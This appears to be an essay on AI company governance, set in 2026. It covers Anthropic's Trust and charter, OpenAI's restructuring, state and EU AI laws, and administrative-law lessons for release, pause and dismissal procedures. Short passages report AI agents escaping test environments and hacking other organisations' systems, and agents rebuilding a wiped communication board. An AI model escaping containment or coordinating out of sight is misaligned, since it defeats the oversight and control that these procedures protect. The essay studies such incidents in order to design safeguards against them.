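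By September 2026 the charter had changed again. Loops found no provision in it that let stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trustees' consent and large majorities of several classes of stock. Loops suspected that the agreement that created the Trust included a separate way to dissolve it, but Anthropic had not published that agreement.

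The listing shifted the power to overrule the trustees toward people inside the company. The founders cannot overrule them with 50.1 percent of the vote alone, because the trustees elect and remove their four directors through a separate class of stock. But the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them, according to Mowshowitz. Employees vote through Class E, which Anthropic limits to certain matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the plan as a way for employees to break ties on some corporate issues. One of the trustees' four seats needs additional approval, and a dispute over it can go to the employees.

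Amazon and Google are a smaller threat to the Trust than AI Lab Watch feared. Zinner reports that after the offering Amazon held about 14.6 percent of Anthropic's stock and Google about 13.4 percent, but in Class N shares, which normally have no vote. They could still pressure the company because they supply its computing power, though Zinner notes that their contracts do not show that they have.

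It is less clear that employees would protect the trustees from the founders. Many of them joined because they cared about safety, and some know more about the models than any trustee. But they also work for the founders, and most own stock that would lose value if the trustees blocked a major release. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than nine in ten employees sided with him within days. If Anthropic's employees were as loyal to their founders, even requiring 90 percent of the employee vote would not protect the trustees. An employee vote would work better as a check if it were secret and held after the trustees had several weeks to explain themselves.

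There is still a good case for letting somebody overrule the trustees. They appoint their own successors by majority vote and can renew their one-year terms without limit. Their special share never expires. If nobody could overrule them, Anthropic would be stuck with trustees who became careless or fell under the influence of a hostile government. Mowshowitz thinks the current trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Entrenching their power would make any gap in their expertise harder to fix.

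The trustees' influence also depends on what their directors do. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that under the filing, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The board now has a safety and risk committee, and in October both its members were directors the trustees had chosen. That committee would be a natural place to examine a proposed change to the RSP before the full board votes.

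### How Anthropic could entrench its safety policy

Anthropic could give the trustees a veto over changes that loosen the RSP. The company would need to write the veto into its charter, because the board could delete a veto that existed only in the policy. Under Delaware law, a charter amendment ordinarily needs a board vote and then a stockholder vote, so neither the directors nor the founders could remove the veto alone.

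The charter should contain the amendment procedure but not the safety standards. If it named particular tests, the company might have to hold a stockholder vote to replace a test that models had learned to recognize. A short clause would be enough. Stricter rules would take effect at once, while looser rules would need the trustees' consent and take effect after 90 days. The trustees could shorten the delay if they agreed in writing that the old rule was a mistake. This exception would have let Anthropic fix a badly worded footnote within days in May 2025, provided that people with no stake in the launch agreed the wording was bad.

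Executives would then have a reason to write vague rules, which they could reinterpret without amending anything. The Responsible Scaling Officer already decides how to interpret the policy. The trustees should therefore receive every significant interpretation and be able to treat it as an amendment. This would give the trustees more work, and Anthropic might occasionally lose an argument with them.

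### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI made some of its promises to outsiders. It began as a charity, and the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, can go to court to protect charitable assets. OpenAI needed both to accept its plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. They accepted it in October 2025, with conditions.

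The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, although it owned only about a quarter of the stock. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation usually have to balance its mission against shareholders' profits. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

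The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) became a committee of the foundation. It can halt a release or order the company to add protections. Its chair sits on the foundation's board and can attend the company's board meetings, but may not be one of the company's directors. The chief executive can rewrite the Preparedness Framework, but loosening its thresholds doesn't remove a release from the committee's authority, because the committee can act even if a model meets OpenAI's own thresholds.

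This is stronger entrenchment than anything in Anthropic's RSP, because OpenAI can't release itself from the agreement. The agreement protects the committee's power but doesn't ensure that the committee uses it. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so most of the people overseeing the company were also running it. The attorneys general would probably notice if OpenAI abolished the committee, but they have many other duties and are much less likely to notice if the committee approves everything.

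OpenAI was unusual in needing the state's permission to restructure. Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general has had the same opportunity to set conditions for it.

### Laws that hold a company to its own policy

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. A developer that makes a material change to the framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. This resembles the rule in *Fox* that an agency must admit a change of policy and give reasons for it, but no judge checks whether the developer's reasons are good, and the developer can publish them up to a month after the change.

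The act lets companies decide most of what their frameworks say, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little, or by removing a promise it finds too demanding and publishing a reason. According to a footnote in version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic deals with legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate documents. If those documents contain weaker commitments than the RSP, the company can weaken the RSP without changing the text that the state enforces, though the act also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

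Only California's attorney general can bring a case over violations of these rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so the maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of revenue. Bad publicity and the risk of investor lawsuits probably matter more to the company than the fine.

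A company's legal duty to follow its own framework can be hard to enforce when the framework is vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the act by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without protections that its framework required for models with "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and that its framework was ambiguous on this point. If a company can choose how to interpret its own ambiguous rules, it has an incentive to write them ambiguously.

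New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Both states now mainly regulate what companies must write, disclose and report, and leave release decisions to the companies. The federal government may also try to overturn these laws, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

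### The European Commission can restrict a model

The European Union goes further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. A signatory that updates its safety framework must record what changed and why, and give the EU's AI Office, a regulator, an unredacted copy of the new version within five business days. That is much sooner than under California's rule, which gives developers 30 days to publish a justification.

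Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue continued at its third-quarter rate for a year, 3 percent would be about $2 billion, or two thousand times California's maximum fine for a single violation. Because the duties come from the law, a company can't avoid them by rewriting its policy.

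The Commission has barely begun to use these powers. On December 4, 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organizations' systems. A large fine would give every developer a reason to keep its safety promises, including those it could easily delete.

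The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts some research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption covers these incidents. If they are right, the Commission could restrict a dangerous model once it was on the market, but could do little about an unreleased one, like the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face.

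## How much procedure should each decision carry, and when may it be skipped?

Laws and charters can make a safeguard hard to remove, which is a good reason to require it selectively. A company that gave every decision public notice, a hearing, a waiting period and a supermajority vote would need months to make even a minor correction to its safety policy. American courts have faced a similar problem for decades, because the Constitution entitles people to a fair process before the government takes away a job or a benefit, but the government can't hold a trial every time.

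### A disabled worker and a three-part test

George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter that his disability seemed to have ended. He disagreed in writing, but the agency stood by its view and his benefits ended. He could have had a hearing with an administrative judge after that, but he sued for the right to have one before his benefits were cut off.

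In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled six to two that the government could stop Eldridge's disability benefits before giving him a hearing. The justices weighed what the person stands to lose, how many mistakes an extra procedure would prevent, and what that procedure would cost the government. Eldridge would get full back payments if he won later. Decisions to stop benefits depended mostly on written medical reports, so an in-person hearing would probably have changed few results, and hearings for everyone who asked would have been expensive.

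The mistake was less reversible than the promise of back payments made it look, because a final decision could take more than a year. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and his family had lost its furniture, neither of which back payments would return.

An AI company can use the same test if it adds reversibility and the cost of delay. The net value of a safeguard is then

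e × H × (1 − r) − f × B − C − D

where e is how far the safeguard lowers the chance of a false approval, H is the harm from one, and r is the share of that harm the company could repair after discovering its mistake. The safeguard also raises the chance of a false hold by f, and each false hold loses B. C is the cost of running the procedure and D is the cost of the delay.

In the invented example used earlier to explain option value, a two-week review cost 4 and prevented an expected loss of 45, assuming that the company could repair none of the harm. If it could repair half, the review would still prevent a loss of 22.5. The review stops being worthwhile only if the company could repair more than 91 percent. A company could probably repair more than that if the harm came from a chatbot's irritating tone, but it could repair far less if the harm came from a dangerous model whose weights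 are public.

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the court's test counts errors but leaves out the dignity of being heard. The formula similarly measures decision quality but not legitimacy. Legitimacy matters more for a dismissal than for a model release, because staff can reverse a dismissal by refusing to accept it. A hearing may therefore be worth holding even if it changes no director's vote.

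### How sensible procedures add up to a bad one

In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), the law professor Nicholas Bagley argues that American agencies must follow so many procedures that they struggle to do their jobs. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 required fairly little. Courts later made agencies disclose their evidence and answer every important comment, and Congress and several presidents added reviews of costs, paperwork, data quality and effects on small businesses. Each addition was easy to defend, but together they can stop an agency from acting, which is why some politicians propose more of them.

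Bagley accepts that procedures have benefits. He calls choosing among them an "optimization problem" and says we lack good evidence about what most of them do. According to an essay from the Niskanen Center, a think tank, his argument has persuaded "abundance" liberals such as Ezra Klein and Jen Pahlka.

If a company repeats the two-week review, each repetition prevents less loss. The first review catches 60 percent of flaws and prevents a loss of 45. If each later review catches 60 percent of the flaws that remain, the second prevents a loss of 18, the third 7.2 and the fourth 2.9, which is less than the 4 it costs. Real reviewers also tend to miss the same flaws, so a company should probably stop even sooner. Reviews can still accumulate, because someone who looked at the fourth by itself would find it as thorough as the first.

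Thomas McGarity and other legal scholars have long argued that rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that demanding procedures lead agencies to write fewer rules and to write them more slowly. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested this claim twice. In 2010 they found that procedural requirements did not generally prevent agencies from issuing rules or delay them unreasonably. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), they examined Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990 and found mixed and fairly weak evidence that the problem was serious or widespread.

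These tests are good evidence against the broad claim, but they can't rule out a narrower one. The data omit rules that officials never proposed because they dreaded the process. An average over many routine rules can hide long delays to a few important ones, such as the rule on automatic seatbelts.

Bagley mainly targets procedure that the law imposes, which an agency has to follow even when it serves no purpose. An organization can drop rules it has adopted for itself, as AI companies have done. Delaying the release of a risky AI model also often protects people outside the company, whereas slow regulation of pollution harms the public. Bagley's argument is therefore most relevant to procedures that delay a pause.

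*Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law* (Kovacs, 2019), a reply to Bagley, points to the text of the 1946 act to determine what binds agencies now. Once a year, an AI company could similarly compare the steps its staff follow with those its policy requires. It could then drop the extra steps or write down why it needs them.

### Can procedure keep up with the models?

The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes 50 percent of the time. At that rate, the horizon grows by about 9 percent during a two-week review and more than triples during a six-month consultation. The speed of progress is therefore a strong argument against long procedures but only a weak one against short ones. Fast progress also makes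 checking more important, because a flaw in a more capable model can do more damage and last year's tests may no longer detect it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish two figures for each new generation of models: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team took to finish a review it had defined in advance. If reviews fall behind, a company may build up "review debt" by training its next model before anyone has settled serious questions about the last one. A board could use the figures to see when it needs to hire more reviewers or delay the next training run, but they don't measure safety, since a long review can be a poor one.

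### How agencies use their emergency exception

Even a well-chosen procedure can be too slow in an emergency. US agencies can skip notice and comment for "good cause", meaning the usual steps would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. A government manual from 1947 gives the example of an accident investigation that reveals an urgent need for a new air safety rule. Courts read the exception narrowly and want agencies to document the threat, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025).

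Agencies often skip the proposal stage. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated that agencies published no proposal for about 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of other rules between 2003 and 2010. Agencies cited good cause for 77 percent of the major rules that skipped this step. Some of these rules left little to discuss because they corrected technical errors or Congress had dictated their content.

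GAO examined 123 major rules that agencies had issued without first proposing them. Agencies asked for comments after issuing 77 of these rules, but never responded to comments on 26 of those, including one that had drawn 4,627 comments. When agencies did respond, they often improved the rule. This is one of the better arguments against critics of procedure, because it suggests that outsiders had useful things to say even about rules that agencies had thought too urgent to discuss beforehand.

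A second GAO report, *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), covers major rules from January 2013 to January 2025. Before the pandemic, agencies issued three to ten major rules a year without first publishing a proposal. The number rose to 45 in 2020 and later fell, as one would hope with an emergency power. But of 116 interim rules, which took effect before the public could comment, 55 percent were never followed by a final rule.

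In April 2025, President Trump told agencies to use the exception to repeal rules they considered unlawful. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) found that few agencies had relied on that theory, but that many had stretched the exception in other ways. The Energy Department, for example, repealed a rule on showerheads a week after the president ordered it to, and gave no other reason. The paper also cites a Union of Concerned Scientists count showing that about 31 percent of final rules issued between January 20 and July 31, 2025 had skipped notice and comment. That is no higher than GAO's figures for 2003 to 2010, although the two counts may not be comparable, so the change is clearer in the reasons agencies give than in how often they skip the procedure.

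An agency can benefit from the exception without ever having to justify it. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave oil and gas companies more time to meet limits on methane and other emissions, and said that asking for comments first was unnecessary. Environmental groups sued. In December the EPA issued a final rule that took account of comments received since July, and the court dismissed the lawsuit over the first rule as moot without deciding whether the EPA had good cause. The companies had already had the extra time for months.

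### Four limits on emergency action

AI companies can avoid most of these problems with four rules. First, one named person should make the emergency decision and write down at the time what the threat is and why it can't wait. That person should not be in charge of a launch or project that would benefit from the decision. Second, the action should go no further than the emergency requires. If a safeguard fails on one product, the company may need to change that product immediately, but it doesn't need to rewrite its safety policy.

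Third, the decision should expire automatically. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Its *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024) recommends that agencies ultimately confirm, change or withdraw an interim rule, but treats an expiry date as optional. GAO's 55 percent figure is a good reason for a company to make expiry compulsory. Any extension should go through the ordinary procedure, or the company could renew an emergency measure indefinitely.

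Fourth, somebody independent should review the decision afterward. ACUS would let the public comment on the claim of an emergency as well as on the rule, and a company's reviewer should likewise examine both the claim and the decision. The review should happen even if the company has already replaced the decision, because otherwise the company could escape scrutiny as the EPA did.

### An emergency stop is not an emergency release

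An unnecessary stop usually delays a company by a few days, while a bad release may be impossible to take back. One authorized person should therefore be able to stop a model immediately and explain later. Some stops should be automatic. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move by a preset amount, so that nobody has to decide in a panic. A company could similarly end a test whenever a model reaches the open internet without permission.

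Shutting down a model can also do harm. If hospitals rely on it, switching it off without warning could hurt patients, so the company should be able to block one dangerous function and leave the rest running. It should plan these partial stops in advance with its largest users. Stix and colleagues also recommend that companies prepare emergency plans with governments.

Real emergencies that call for a release are rarer. Attackers might be exploiting a software flaw that only a new model can find, or a company might need to replace a model whose safeguards have failed. An independent director should have to approve any such release, and only identified defenders or existing users should get access. The company must be able to withdraw that access, and it should never publish weights under an emergency rule.

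A competitor's launch doesn't count as an emergency. The Congressional Research Service notes that economic harm may justify skipping public comment if it is substantial and unforeseeable, and AI companies can foresee that their rivals will release new models. Courts have also refused to accept an approaching deadline as a sufficient excuse, so an executive shouldn't be allowed to skip procedure because they promised customers a launch date.

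### Calling the decision something else

A company can skip a procedure without an emergency if it can argue that the rule never applied. Government agencies do this too. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* reports that in March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that work on border control and immigration fell under an exception to public comment. In February 2026 the Justice Department changed how its immigration appeals board handles cases, and claimed exceptions for foreign affairs and for internal procedure. A federal court rejected both claims for parts of the rule and struck those parts down. It found that they went beyond internal procedure because many people facing deportation would lose their appeals automatically, and that the foreign affairs argument would exempt almost any immigration rule. The government has appealed.

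"Deployment" is the most important label for AI companies. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 laws and bills and found that "deploy" could usually cover use inside the company, and that some definitions explicitly included it. A company whose own policy leaves the word undefined could run a model on thousands of internal tasks and claim that it hadn't deployed anything.

Three disputes over the safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft show how important these questions can be. The first, described earlier, was over Altman's statement to the directors that three enhancements to GPT-4 had passed review. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, adds that Helen Toner later learned that the joint board had approved only one. The other two concerned the GPT-4 test in India and whether OpenAI's lawyers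 had cleared a model to skip review.

Altman denies misleading the directors. In 2024, Microsoft initially told the *New York Times* that the tests in India had not used GPT-4. It then acknowledged that they had used an early version of the model and that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand.

A shared log could have settled the first dispute quickly, because the directors could have read the other body's decisions themselves instead of relying on Altman to report them. The other two disputes raise the question of what the joint board had to review. Someone could sincerely believe that a small test in one country isn't a launch, or that an improved version isn't a new model. The public accounts don't show whether anyone at Microsoft reasoned this way about India.

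A company can make this kind of evasion harder by basing a rule's coverage on what a model can do and who can access it, whatever the project is called. In doubtful cases, the rule should apply until someone outside the project decides otherwise, preferably within a day so that harmless work isn't held up. The company should log every decision that a rule doesn't apply, and an independent director should check some of them at random. If a company made 200 such decisions in a year and 10 were wrong, a random check of 30 would have an 81 percent chance of including at least one mistake.

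### Three decisions, three sets of safeguards

| | Releasing a powerful model's weights | Pausing training after an incident | Dismissing a chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Five of seven directors | Any one of a few named people | A majority of the directors without a personal stake |
| Notice | To outside testers and likely targets, weeks ahead | None | None before a suspension, then the charges the same day |
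| Reasons | A full statement, begun before anyone sets a date | One paragraph at once, a full account within a week | Written before the suspension, released with it |
| Waiting period | Until the tests that could change the decision are done | None | Two or three days between suspension and final vote |
| Dissent | An outside evaluator can pause the release | Staff who oppose restarting speak to the directors | The directors hear the executive's reply |
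| Emergency route | None | The pause itself | Suspension on full pay |

**Releasing weights** needs the most procedure because the company can repair almost none of the harm from a mistaken release, and most of that harm would fall on outsiders. Waiting also hurts the company less than it might seem, since it can sell access to the model on its own servers in the meantime. An unnecessary delay mainly hurts researchers and small companies that want a copy they can run and modify themselves, but they can still get the weights a month later.

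Starting a pause in training needs almost no procedure. Suppose a week's pause does 2 units of harm but prevents 1,500 units if the incident is a sign of serious trouble. Pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of serious trouble is above 1 in 750, and the person on duty can judge that without a meeting. Like the pauses proposed earlier, this one should end on a fixed date, here after a week, unless the directors extend it.

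Restarting deserves more care than stopping. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that during the 2026 OpenAI incident, the company rebuilt a service its agents had been using to communicate and wiped their message board. The agents built a new board within days after the evaluations restarted. Before a restart, someone outside the training team should confirm that the company has found the cause, not just removed the symptom. If nobody has found the cause by the end of the week, the directors have a good reason to extend the pause.

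It is harder to decide how much procedure a dismissal should carry. As explained earlier, advance warning, a long wait or a supermajority requirement could let a chief executive avoid a justified dismissal, so the board should rely on a short hearing and on reasons that staff can judge for themselves. *Mathews* describes a similar sequence that the Supreme Court had upheld for dismissing federal employees: notice, a copy of the charge, time to reply in writing and a chance to speak, with a full hearing after the dismissal.

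The board needs to have its written reasons ready before anyone outside it knows of the decision. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that in November 2023, Murati and other executives gave OpenAI's directors 30 minutes to explain Sam Altman's dismissal or resign, or the executive team would quit. Four directors and their lawyers can't agree on a statement in half an hour, but they can send out one that already exists.
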